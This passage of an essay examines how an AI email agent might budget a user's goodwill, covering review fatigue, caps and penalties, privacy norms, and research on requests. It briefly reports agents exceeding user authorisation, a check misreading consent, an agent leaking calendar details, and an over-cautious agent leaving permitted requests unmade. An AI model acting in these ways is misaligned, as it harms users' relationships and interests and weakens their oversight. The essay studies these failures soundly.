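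A research vendor measured attention directly by giving 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job in an artificial environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

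The testers added little to the automated check, stopping only six of the 116 commands it let through. A system that blocked every command flagged by either the testers or the check would have caught 89.6 per cent.

The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Dana would pass 50 before she finished approving her 60 invitations. This decline is approval fatigue, the same problem the Model Spec describes when it warns about people confirming out of habit. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permissions or turned off the prompts for shell commands.

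It isn't clear whether Dana would review emails better or worse than the testers reviewed shell commands. She cares what Ruth thinks of her, whereas the testers had nothing of their own at risk, and an email is easier to read than a shell command. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an email that hurts someone can look ordinary.

A quick look can be worthwhile even if it catches few bad drafts. If Dana glanced at each draft for six seconds and caught 13.6 per cent of the bad ones, those six seconds would save her 1.36 minutes. But she would be making a mistake if she relied on the glance as if it were a careful reading.

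### Drafts that look fine

The study by Zhang, Guo and Li comes closer to Dana's situation, because its participants judged messages to people. Each participant imagined one of six situations, such as replying to a friend, Emily, who wanted help with a job opportunity. They wrote their own message, then read an agent's draft and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. Every agent draft disclosed something sensitive, such as another candidate's traumatic experience in the reply to Emily. The researchers mentioned privacy only afterwards, when they asked how harmful each disclosure would be.

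On average, people's own messages disclosed 15.7 per cent of the information they later rated harmful to share. The messages they chose disclosed 55.0 per cent if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's draft, and 38.4 per cent if it doesn't. Only 28.3 per cent of participants both chose their own message and gave privacy as a reason, while others chose based on tone or wording.

These results weaken the argument that Dana should approve drafts because she knows her friends. The participants had the relevant knowledge, since they mostly left the harmful details out when they wrote their own versions, but they didn't use it when they read someone else's text. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because Zhang and colleagues picked drafts with leaks in them, mostly from models that are now old, and nobody had to actually send anything. But writing their own version first probably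 also made the participants more alert than Dana would be if she saw only the agent's draft.

Doctors at Stanford made a similar error with real patients. Chen and colleagues compared 132 AI drafts that the doctors used with 1,438 that they didn't. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors and the others averaged 0.69, so the doctors did avoid many bad ones. They were good at noticing a wrong name in the greeting or an unanswered question. But missed warnings and missed referrals to more urgent care made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the drafts they used than in the drafts they didn't use. A language model labelled these errors, with the imperfect accuracy already described, and the doctors may have corrected some before replying. Still, it makes sense that doctors would find a missing sentence harder to notice than a wrong one.

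People are also more confident in their reviews than they should be. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that made a test fail, but when the tests passed they often missed the defects and remained highly confident. Damage to goodwill rarely produces anything like a failed test. The email to Ruth, for example, would have had correct spelling, a valid address and a polite first line.

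Expertise only partly protects people from accepting bad suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. Dana knows her own friendships well, so she would probably resist a bad draft better than a stranger could, but she might still approve one after weeks of good drafts.

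Two minutes per message may also be too low an estimate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which access to AI drafts increased the time doctors spent reading and did not reduce the time they spent replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in trials used few of the drafts and edited almost all the ones they used before sending them. Reviewing drafts with that much editing might catch a lot of mistakes, but it would leave Dana with little reason to use an agent.

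### Every message, the plan or only the flagged ones

Dana can keep an approval step without reading every draft. She could approve the plan once, including the list of people, the order and what the agent may offer them. She could also have an automated check pick out the drafts that need her attention.

Some evidence supports checking partway through a job. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's reasoning to tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can ruin everything after it. In its study, 48 participants supervised agents that sometimes went wrong. They finished 13.54 per cent faster with confirmation points during the task than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the confirmation points. The participants could go back and redo steps after a mistake. Dana can redo a list of names but not 60 sent invitations, so the case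 for checking the list first is even stronger for her.

The table compares the options for 100 messages, two of which are bad. One has a mistake in its plan, such as the wrong recipient, and the other has a mistake in its wording. Each bad message that goes out counts as 500 lost minutes. Dana spends ten minutes on a plan and two on a message, and she catches 80 per cent of the mistakes in what she reviews, except in the row for tired reading. The automated check also flags a tenth of the good drafts. All the figures except the 13.6 per cent are invented.

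| What Dana approves | Minutes of review | Bad messages sent | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| Every message, tired (catches 13.6%) | 200 | 1.73 | 1,064 |
| Every message, carefully | 200 | 0.40 | 400 |
| Only the plan | 10 | 1.20 | 610 |
| Only flagged messages, if the check flags half the bad ones | 22 | 1.20 | 622 |
| Only flagged messages, if the check flags 90% of the bad ones | 23 | 0.56 | 303 |
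| The plan, then flagged messages, if the check flags half the bad ones | 31 | 0.72 | 391 |

Reading every message carefully works well in theory, but it takes over three hours, and the evidence suggests that Dana would not stay careful for that long. Approving the plan and then the flagged messages does about as well overall and takes half an hour. It is also easier for her to stay attentive, since she reads about ten drafts instead of 100.

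Reading only flagged messages works better than carefully reading everything if the check flags at least 78 per cent of the bad drafts. Anthropic's check exceeded that rate on commands. In the closest test on messages, at Stanford, the model that could consult past replies found 59 of the 102 errors the physician labelled, or 58 per cent. Newer models may well find more, but they still can't learn from the inbox that Sam and Priya aren't speaking.

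An automated check may also misjudge what the user has agreed to. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's check wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions, but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Dana's agent could similarly take "sort out the speakers" as permission to tell Ruth's manager why Ruth can't come. Anthropic says its check does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

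Dana can decide which people count as high stakes, because she knows how much each relationship matters to her. If offending a stranger would be as bad for her as losing ten minutes, a careful two-minute review of a draft to that stranger saves her only about ten seconds on average, so it isn't worthwhile for her own interests. If losing Ruth's friendship would be as bad as losing 50 hours, the same review saves an average of 8 minutes even if Dana catches only 13.6 per cent of the bad drafts, and 48 minutes if she catches 80 per cent. She should therefore read everything that goes to Ruth, whatever the result of the automated check.

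Dana could also test herself the way the vendor tested the programmers. Every so often, the software could put a bad draft in her queue, block it from being sent, and tell her if she approved it. After a few months she would have a rough idea of what share of bad drafts she catches, which is the one number in the calculation that nobody else can supply. Leaving drafts in the queue too long is also a problem, since some requests would never be made.

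For the few people who matter most, such as Ruth, Dana might do better to write the message herself and have the agent check the recipients, the attachments and the older messages underneath. Zhang and colleagues' participants were more discreet when they wrote the messages themselves. The agent would probably have found the remark about the talk, which was already in the thread.

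## The case that goodwill is not a budget

If Dana herself writes to Ruth to ask for a favour, Ruth may like her better for it. In that case, Dana's budget subtracts 3 units for the request when it should add some. Critics of goodwill budgets can draw on several older arguments like this one from economics, philosophy and psychology. Most predate email agents, so they need some adapting.

### Requests that build goodwill

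In "Against Parsimony" (1984), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that love and public spirit may grow with use and decline without it, as the ability to speak a foreign language does. He was disputing economists' common advice that a society should treat these resources as scarce, rely on self-interest wherever it can, and save them for emergencies. Robert Putnam later applied Hirschman's idea to trust.

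People who cite Hirschman's essay often leave out his view that benevolence, unlike skill in a language, grows with practice only up to a point. He thought it weakens when nobody calls on it and becomes scarce when people call on it too much. He added that nobody knows exactly how much is too little or too much, and that these limits change.

As a made-up example of the general shape, suppose that Ruth's goodwill changes each month by 4n − n² − 2 units, where n is the number of favours Dana asks for.

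| Requests in a month | Change in Ruth's goodwill |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 |
| 3 | +1 |
| 4 | −2 |
| 5 | −7 |

Two requests a month are best here, and making none does as much harm as making four. Making none would be best if each request used up a fixed amount of goodwill, or if goodwill recovered while the agent waited, as in the Food Rescue model. Silence may restore goodwill over a week, as an annoyance fades, but reduce it over a year, as a friendship fades.

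The best-known evidence that a request can increase goodwill comes from an experiment Jon Jecker and David Landy published in 1969. According to The Preamble's *The Ben Franklin Effect*, 74 student volunteers entered an academic contest for cash prizes. Jecker privately asked some of the winners to give the money back, because he had been funding the contest himself. A secretary asked others to return it for the sake of the department, and nobody asked the rest. The winners Jecker had asked liked him best, followed by those nobody had asked, and those the secretary had asked liked him least.

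Jecker and Landy expected this because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Effectiviology's *The Benjamin Franklin Effect* quotes their reasoning that someone who does a favour for a person they dislike or feel neutral about has no good reason for it, and so decides that the person deserved it. If so, the effect should be weak with Ruth, who already has a reason to help, and strongest with strangers. But it depends on people doing the favour, and 19 out of 20 strangers on Dana's list would say no.

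Dissonance theory, which is behind the prediction, is less secure than it was. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the failure of the largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat one of the theory's main experiments. That experiment didn't involve favours, so the 1969 result could still be right for another reason. Perhaps people like being asked because it shows someone trusts them.

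The psychologist Yu Niiya found something similar while studying *amae*, a Japanese word for presuming on another person's indulgence. Niiya's *2009 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* describes an experiment in the United States and Japan with a partner who was secretly working for the researcher. Participants came to like the partner more only if the partner asked them for a favour. In an earlier questionnaire that Niiya cites, Japanese respondents rated people who sometimes lean on others as more likeable than people who never do, which fits Hirschman's curve well.

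Neither experiment gives much support for having an agent ask, though. Dana's agent is more like the secretary than like Jecker, and participants liked Jecker less after the secretary's request than after no request. The secretary was also asking on behalf of a department, which may have put people off. Niiya's study is closer to Dana's case. Business Insider's *Harness the power of the 'Ben Franklin Effect'* reports that liking did not rise when the experimenter, rather than the partner, asked participants to help the partner. So an agent's request may impose the usual burden without the compliment of being asked. If Ruth believes Dana wrote the email, she may still feel complimented until she learns that the agent wrote it.

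The first argument therefore gives Dana a good reason to ask Ruth for things, and a weaker reason to let the agent ask. It also shows that a cap is incomplete, because an agent that never contacts Ruth stays within any cap while Ruth slowly forgets about Dana.

### What friends refuse to trade

The philosopher Joseph Raz had a different objection to putting a price on friendship. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than one but not the other. Suppose Dana can spend an evening with Ruth or work a shift that pays $200, and neither seems better. If the two were equal in value, raising the pay to $210 would make the shift the better choice. If the shift still doesn't seem better at $210, the two were not equal, and no common scale ranks them.

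Raz then makes the stronger claim that someone who would consider exchanging a friend for money isn't capable of having friends in the full sense, because refusing the exchange is part of what friendship is. On this view, a friend doesn't treat the question as a matter of finding the right sum, which is different from thinking that friendship is worth more than any sum. In Dana's objective, λ is the number of speakers that a unit of Ruth's goodwill is worth, so on Raz's view Dana can't hold the attitude it describes and remain Ruth's friend.

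Raz accepts that people make such choices but denies that every choice is a trade. Dana might miss Ruth's birthday for a well-paid shift, and an economist who watched enough of these decisions could work out a price, but on his view she need not have traded the birthday for the pay. Someone may take a job that keeps them away from their spouse for a month and still feel insulted if a stranger offers the same money for a month's separation. The time apart and the pay are the same, but accepting the stranger's offer means selling the time together.

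This distinction is hard to build into an agent that maximises a score, because a score ranks every pair of options. If λ is 0.2 and a favour from Ruth counts as 3 units, the agent asks Ruth whenever the chance that she accepts is above 60 per cent. It has no way to treat the question as improper. Leaving Ruth out of the objective doesn't help, because the agent then asks her whenever that chance is above zero.

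The cap of 25 units has a similar but less visible fault. One request to a close colleague uses as much of the cap as three requests to acquaintances, so the agent still trades one person off against others. A separate limit for Ruth, such as two requests a month, avoids that tradeoff. Anyone can still calculate how much a third request would have brought in, but Dana needn't accept that figure as the value of anything. Similarly, it would be odd to say that people who never work on Sundays have put a price on Sunday just because they give up a day's wages each week.

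Raz's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a penalty than to a limit for each person. It doesn't show that counting favours is wrong. Friends notice when they have asked for a lot lately, and most then hold back without working out what the next favour would be worth.

### When a limit becomes an allowance

Stating a limit may also change how people behave towards it. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee for day care was 1,400 shekels. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine without saying why. The table gives the average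 number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The paper offers two main explanations. Before the fine, nobody had told parents what would happen if they were often late, and they may have feared that the centre would eventually expel the child. The fine suggested that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy as often as they liked. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation, and they thought a large enough fine would have worked.

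In one experiment, people answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat fee. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered only the flat fee. A tiny price can apparently be worse than none, which is a concern for any plan to charge 0.2 units for bothering a stranger.

Some people doubt the day-care study. Econlib quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. On Andrew Gelman's blog, in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), Nick Brown finds it suspicious that the number of children in each centre appears never to change. A reader replies that the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre, which is consistent with the data table. Another reader points to an online survey in which respondents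 said that a fine would make them more punctual, though people may not be good at predicting this about themselves.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, tried to answer Rubinstein. They ran the study again in ten centres, recorded each family's lateness, and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to phone them. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest in families that were already late most often. The paper is a short draft that gives the start of the fine as the fourth week in one sentence and the fifth in another.

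A fine had the opposite effect in a French town. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the 32 leisure centres of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a penalty that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child as a last resort. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff and said little about money. The town introduced all these features together, so the figures don't separate their effects. Lateness was also already rare in Asnières, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups, compared with nearly 5 per cent in the Haifa centres before their fine.

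Together, the studies suggest that a small, flat, unexplained charge can weaken a norm, but a charge people understand as defending the norm may not. Dana's 25 units are flat and unexplained.

An agent under a cap treats unused goodwill as free, even without the psychology of a Haifa parent. Suppose it has 6 units left on Friday that expire at midnight. It would use them to ask two more close colleagues to forward the announcement, even though this might add only 0.1 expected acceptances. Adding a penalty of 0.05 acceptances per unit to the cap would stop this, because the penalty for 6 units would be 0.3, more than the expected gain.

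An agent built on a language model might also treat a limit in its instructions as a target. Dana could easily test this by running the same task on a copy of her mailbox, with and without the words "up to ten requests", and counting the drafts. The parents in Haifa learned the price from a notice on the bulletin board, but Dana could leave the number out of her agent's instructions and have the software block the eleventh message.

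Dana most resembles those parents. She used to hold back because asking was embarrassing, and now she sees on a screen that she has four requests left this month. The people she asks get nothing from her restraint except fewer emails, just as the fines in Haifa went to the owner of the centre and not to the teacher who stayed late.

### A mentor's credit and a client's offence

Suppose the agent sends a charming note to Nadia, Dana's mentor, and a careless one to Omar, a client. Nadia's goodwill rises by 5 units and Omar's falls by 5. The combined total is unchanged, but Dana may be about to lose a client, because Nadia's added goodwill does nothing to restore Omar's.

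Hollander's credits belong to separate groups, and in Coleman's account particular people owe the favours. Goodwill also depends on what is being asked. Ruth might gladly speak at three of Dana's events and still resent being asked to look over Dana's tax return.

Experiments by Belmi and Pfeffer give this some indirect support. In five studies, people felt less obliged to return a favour in an organisation than in their personal lives, partly because they were less inclined to think the helper's motives were genuine. At work they were also more likely to consider how useful the helper would be to them later. Ruth is both a friend and a colleague of Dana's, so a favour Dana did for her last year might count for a lot in their friendship and for little at work. The studies looked at returning favours, so they don't show whether people take offence differently in the two settings.

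If Dana kept a balance for each of 60 people and each of four purposes, she would have 240 balances, most of which would never have a message recorded in them. Complete separation would also be inaccurate, because people influence each other's opinions of Dana. Nadia might recommend her to Omar, and Omar might warn a friend about her. Keeping the accounts separate is still the safer mistake, because an agent with a pooled account could treat being nice to Nadia, who is easier to please, as making up for offending Omar.

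### Judging whether a message fits

Most critics who reject the budget would have the agent check whether a message suits the relationship. The best-developed account of this is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. She describes any flow of information by five things: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. The flow is appropriate if all five fit the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but may not tell the patient's employer.

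Applied to Dana's mail, the theory catches mistakes that counting can't.

| What the agent sends | Terms on which people shared it | Recipient | Fits the norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's opinion of Ruth's talk | Between two organisers | Ruth | No |
| Ruth's plan to retire | With a friend, in confidence | Ruth's manager | No |
| The schedule for the day | For everyone taking part | Ruth | Yes |

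The first row describes the forwarded thread that passed both the rate limit and the novelty check. An agent that asked about the terms would have sent only the schedule.

However, contextual integrity concerns information, and a fifth request in a month may disclose none. To cover goodwill, the critics have to add norms about who may ask whom, for what, and how soon after the last request, and the timing norm is hard to state without a number.

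Agents that deal with each other need norms too. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents arrange meetings on behalf of different people. In one test, five students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a different weekday. The professor's agent named the events on the calendar in every run, though the students needed only the free times. This would clearly violate contextual integrity, because a student asking for a meeting isn't entitled to know what else the professor is doing.

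Chugh and colleagues propose software they call a social harness, which would sit between an agent and everyone else's agents. It would include shared norms for each kind of task that set which agent may speak next and about what. For a meeting, the norms could set how many people must agree, who may postpone it, and when everyone should stop writing. An instructor's agent, but not a student's, might have the authority to announce a new deadline. The harness is a design so far, and Chugh and colleagues leave open who would write the norms and how much the checks would slow things down.

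Their results also contain the strongest argument for counting messages. When GPT-5.4 ran both sides, one student's agent and one professor's agent exchanged 162 messages on average to arrange a half-hour meeting. They booked it early, then kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements. Each message was polite, and an agent judging them one by one might have approved them all. A limit of 20 messages per meeting would have cut off most of the exchange with little risk to the booking. The researchers had not told the agents how to communicate, and they think some guidance might have helped.

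The calendar requests raise a similar problem. Each question about one weekday looked reasonable on its own. Even if the professor's agent had left out the names of the events, its five answers together would have shown the professor's busy times for the whole week. To notice this, the agent would have needed a running record of what it had told everyone.

Personal norms are also harder to write down than the rules for a meeting. Ruth may enjoy a teasing reminder that Sam would find rude, and the agent may not be able to tell this from the inbox. An agent that relies on judgement alone will sometimes be confident and wrong. It will repeat the same mistake with other people, and a limit at least keeps the number of people affected small.

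### A balance that can rise

Defenders of the budget can accept a good deal of this and keep the word. They would keep the separate balance for each recipient, but let a message raise it as well as lower it:

new balance = old balance + effect of the latest message − loss from silence

A request's effect on goodwill can be positive, as when Dana asks Ruth for advice that Ruth enjoys giving, or negative, as when the agent asks for a fourth favour in a month. This answers Hirschman, because requests can build goodwill and neglect can reduce it. It also answers the point about Nadia and Omar, because pleasing Nadia doesn't change Omar's balance.

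They reply to Raz that a cap doesn't have to measure what a relationship is worth. A library can limit loans to ten books at a time without putting a value on reading. Similarly, Dana can decide that two requests a month to Ruth are enough without believing that a third would use up a measurable amount of Ruth's goodwill, and she can change her mind after talking to Ruth.

These two replies are hard to reconcile. Letting the balance rise requires the agent to estimate how each message will affect its recipient, which depends on the judgement about relationships that the critics were asking for. The plain cap requires no such estimate, but it counts welcome and unwelcome requests the same and never prompts the agent to get in touch.

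Dana could use both a norm check and a separate count. The norm check would decide whether a message suits Ruth at all, and the count would limit how many suitable messages Ruth gets. The count needs no units and no λ, and the software can hide it from the agent. It would be a budget only in the loose sense that a considerate person has one. Dana would still have to remember to call Ruth when she didn't want anything from her.

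## The case that caution costs the user more

When Dana's agent decides not to ask for a favour, none of its limits will flag the decision as a mistake, and Dana won't find out that someone would gladly have said yes. Dana is more likely to find out about a bad email, because the recipient may send an angry reply. People who expect agents to be too careful argue that budgets will therefore tend to be too small.

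### Three ways to end up short of speakers

An over-careful agent can leave requests unmade, take up Dana's time with drafts to review, and cause delays. The table uses the same invented acceptance rates as before. In the second row, Dana reads five drafts a day and spends two minutes on each.

| What the agent may do | Expected acceptances | Dana's review time | Last invitation goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
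| Write to all 60 people at once | 12 | None | Day 1 |
| Write to all 60 after Dana has read each draft | 12 | 2 hours | Day 12 |
| Write to two acquaintances a day until it has asked all 30 | 6 | None | Day 15 |
| Write to five acquaintances and stop | 1 | None | Day 1 |

Dana needs five speakers, but under the cap in the last row she gets one on average. About one time in three she gets none, and the chance that all five people accept is roughly 1 in 3,000. The agent would still have stayed within its limit and probably annoyed no one.

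Dana will notice the two hours of review, and she can end the review whenever she likes, as many Claude Code users did when they switched off their permission prompts. She is less likely to notice what she loses from a delay. Suppose people's calendars fill up, so that after a two-week wait each acquaintance has a 15 per cent chance of accepting instead of 20. If she asks all 30, she can then expect 4.5 acceptances on average instead of 6. Dana would see only a few more people replying that they are already busy that day.

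Some delay is worthwhile, since an agent that waits for answers doesn't have to turn away seven people who accepted. But a limit Dana set to prevent spam can easily delay the agent past the date by which she needed an answer.

### How often people say yes

The critics' best evidence is that people are poor judges of how others will respond to a request. In Flynn and Lake's *If you need help, just ask* (2008), participants guessed how many people they would need to approach, then made the requests. Stanford GSB's *Francis Flynn* (2008) describes the requests: borrowing a stranger's phone, getting someone to fill in a questionnaire, and persuading a student to walk with them at least two blocks towards the campus gym. Participants expected to ask 50 per cent more people than they needed to. Volunteers raising money for a leukaemia charity also overestimated how many people they would need to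 ask, and they underestimated the average donation by $17.

Someone who expects to ask 50 per cent more people than necessary is underestimating the chance of a yes by a third. Other summaries put the error higher. The abstract of Flynn and Lake's paper puts it at up to 50 per cent, and *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016) reports an average of 48 per cent across studies in which participants approached more than 14,000 strangers. If Dana underestimates the chance by half, the acquaintances she gives a 20 per cent chance of accepting really have a 40 per cent chance, and she could fill her five slots by asking about 13 of them instead of 25.

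People also misjudge how much of a nuisance they are. *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (Zhao and Epley, 2022) reports six experiments with 2,118 people. In one, visitors to a botanical garden could have a free instant photo if they asked a stranger to take it. They first predicted how the stranger would feel, and the stranger answered the same questions privately afterwards. The first stranger asked agreed in 46 of 50 cases. A second experiment compared strangers with the visitor's own companions. In a third, held in a laboratory, one participant had to count letters on too many pages while the other had time to spare.

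| Request | Inconvenience askers expected (0 to 10) | Inconvenience helpers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Photo, stranger, first experiment | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Photo, stranger, second experiment | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Photo, friend, partner or relative | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Counting letters in the laboratory | 4.4 | 1.4 |

Six people in the laboratory never asked for help, although the instructions encouraged them to and told them what to say. Of the 101 people who were asked, 100 agreed to help.

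These two errors matter for an agent that budgets goodwill. Suppose λ is 0.2, so the agent asks only if the chance of a yes is above 0.2 for each unit of goodwill the request uses. Dana tells it that an acquaintance has a 15 per cent chance of accepting and that asking uses 1 unit, so it doesn't ask. If the real chance is 30 per cent and the request uses only half a unit, the agent should have asked, since 0.3 is three times the true threshold of 0.1. Both errors make the agent less likely to ask, and it won't discover them because it gets no data from people it never asks. Zhao and Epley make the same point about people who avoid asking.

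### Whether helpers mind

The effect of a yes on goodwill is less clear, because researchers disagree about why people agree to requests. Flynn and Lake's explanation is that refusing is awkward, and that askers fail to appreciate this. *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work* (Bohns and Flynn, 2013) describes an example in which participants asked other people to vandalise a library book. Many of those who agreed protested that they were uncomfortable, but felt unable to say no. If Dana's colleagues agree for that reason, they could accept most requests and still feel a good deal of resentment.

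Zhao and Epley think people mostly help because they want to. In the first garden experiment, 74 per cent of askers expected social pressure to play some part in the stranger's decision, but only 2 per cent of helpers said it had. Helpers also said refusing would have been less uncomfortable than askers expected. In the second experiment, helpers' moods rose by about a quarter of a point on an 11-point scale after they took the photo.

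Helpers may not admit that they felt pressured, even anonymously. More importantly, taking a photo is quick, while giving a talk can take a whole day. Zhao and Epley say that harder requests may feel more coercive, so their results apply much better to asking Sam to forward an announcement than to asking him to speak. We also learn almost nothing from the live experiments about people who refused. If Dana's agent writes to all 60 people, the finding that helpers are happier than expected won't cover the 48 who refuse or ignore the request.

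The disagreement also affects how an agent should word a request. In one of Flynn and Lake's experiments, participants wrongly thought they would get more questionnaires filled in by handing people a flyer than by asking outright. A cautious agent might make the same mistake and soften each invitation until it reads like a hint. But Lake attributes the success of direct requests to the awkwardness of refusing them. Some of the acceptances Dana loses through gentle wording may be ones a considerate person wouldn't want.

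*Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014) proposes that askers often wrongly write off a person who has turned them down once. An agent would make the same mistake if it removed from Dana's list of contacts everyone who had refused a request. It would be worse, though, for the agent to ask those people again because they felt bad about refusing.

Some people who teach themselves to ask freely come to regret it. They assume that anyone who minds will say no, and later hear from friends that saying no to them was hard. They may also get into the habit of asking for help with problems they could have solved alone.

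### The same request by email

Almost all of these requests were made face to face, but Dana's agent sends email. *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016) compared the two directly. In the first study, 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to complete a questionnaire, either in person or from their own university email account. The researchers kept the wording as similar as they could.

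| How the student asked | Expected to agree, out of 10 | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| By email | 5.5 | 0.2 |

At these rates, Dana would fill five slots by asking seven people in person or about 240 by email. The real gap is probably much smaller for her, since her acquaintances know who she is. Roghanizad and Bohns traced the difference to trust. Recipients trusted a stranger less over email than in person, and the senders didn't anticipate this.

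Their second study asked people who had signed up for a paid questionnaire to proofread a document for free. In person, 5.4 out of every 7 people agreed, and by email 2.4 did. But the email figure is too high, because it covers only the 44 of 210 recipients who completed the paid questionnaire. If the other 166 count as refusals, only about 7 per cent of recipients agreed.

This seriously weakens the argument that the agent can ask more freely because people are kinder than they seem. But it doesn't justify the tight cap. If emails work less well than Dana expects, five of them are less likely to bring her the one speaker she was hoping for.

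An agent's request may lack visible effort as well as a face. In the botanical garden, the experimenters noticed that askers were slow to approach anyone and often sounded apologetic. A stranger could see that asking had taken some effort, and perhaps that made them more willing to help. An agent's email takes no effort, and once recipients know this they may feel free to ignore it. None of these experiments varied effort separately from the way of asking, so this is a guess. The laboratory experiment offers slight evidence against it, since helpers were about as willing when the experimenter asked on the other participant's behalf. But the experimenter was still asking in person, and was also running the study.

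Recipients' agents could eventually help settle the dispute about why people say yes to requests. If Ruth's agent answered for her, she would no longer have to turn anyone down herself. Her acceptances would then fall sharply if she had been agreeing because refusing felt awkward, but stay about the same if she had wanted to help.

For now, the agent might help Dana most by choosing seven people for her to phone. She would send fewer messages, review hardly any drafts, and probably get her speakers sooner.

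### People Dana has lost touch with

A limit on requests can also stop messages that ask for nothing. In *The surprise of reaching out*, Liu, Rim and colleagues (2023) found that people underestimate how much others appreciate hearing from them. In two of their 13 studies, students wrote to a friend on campus they hadn't spoken to for a while, and in one of the two they added a small gift. The friends appreciated it more than the students had predicted. In *People underestimate the surprising impact of reaching out, study finds*, from the KU School of Business, one of the researchers said it was unexpectedly hard to find conditions that weakened the effect.

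The effect may be small. Transparent Replications' *Report #7* repeated one of the studies, in which people imagined either contacting an acquaintance or hearing from one. Among the 742 participants, those contacting someone predicted that the person's appreciation would be 4.46 on a seven-point scale, while those hearing from someone rated their own at 4.77. The difference was about 0.3 points, compared with 0.45 in the original study. Transparent Replications also points out that participants may have thought of someone they especially wanted to hear from, without being sure that the feeling was mutual. Some of the studies used real messages instead, but experimenters delivered them, which may have made the messages more memorable.

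Old contacts can be useful as well as pleased to hear from someone. In *Dormant Ties*, Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011) cite research that adults accumulate thousands of relationships but keep up no more than one or two hundred. They asked 224 executives on part-time business courses to seek advice on a work project that mattered to their careers from two people they hadn't communicated with for at least three years, one formerly close and one not. The results compared favourably with those from current contacts. Formerly close contacts offered new information as well as the trust and shared understanding that usually come with a close relationship.

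The executives chose whom to contact, so they could avoid anyone they had quarrelled with, and the researchers encouraged them to phone or meet instead of emailing. That is quite different from an agent emailing every name in Dana's old address book. *The Reconnection Process* (2024), by Rondi, Levin and De Massis, examines how people revive old ties, starting from the observation that they can do it well or badly.

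These results also complicate the idea that a person's balance of goodwill falls when they lose touch with people. Coleman thought that relationships die out when people don't maintain them. But for the executives Levin and colleagues studied, contacts silent for much longer than three years were apparently no less useful than those silent for about three. Dana may lose less goodwill by neglecting a close friend than the critics of budgets suggest. She still loses the help she could have had in the meantime, and an agent that treats a lack of recent emails as a sign of coldness might not suggest the friend at all.

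Dana might not think of the right people either. In a later study, Walter, Levin and Murnighan asked executives which old contacts they preferred to approach for advice. Many were anxious about getting back in touch, so they favoured people they had once spent a lot of time with, who had fewer new things to tell them. An agent wouldn't have that anxiety, and it could search old mail for someone who now works in the right field and suggest that Dana call them.

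Weaker ties have also helped people find jobs. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied the new contacts it recommended to more than 20 million members over five years. When tie strength was measured by the number of contacts two people shared, moderately weak ties led to the most job changes, and the very weakest led to fewer. A check that holds back every message to a new person would hold back many of these useful ties. However, LinkedIn was suggesting connections, which recipients can accept with one click, whereas a job referral requires much more of them.

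### An agent that keeps in touch

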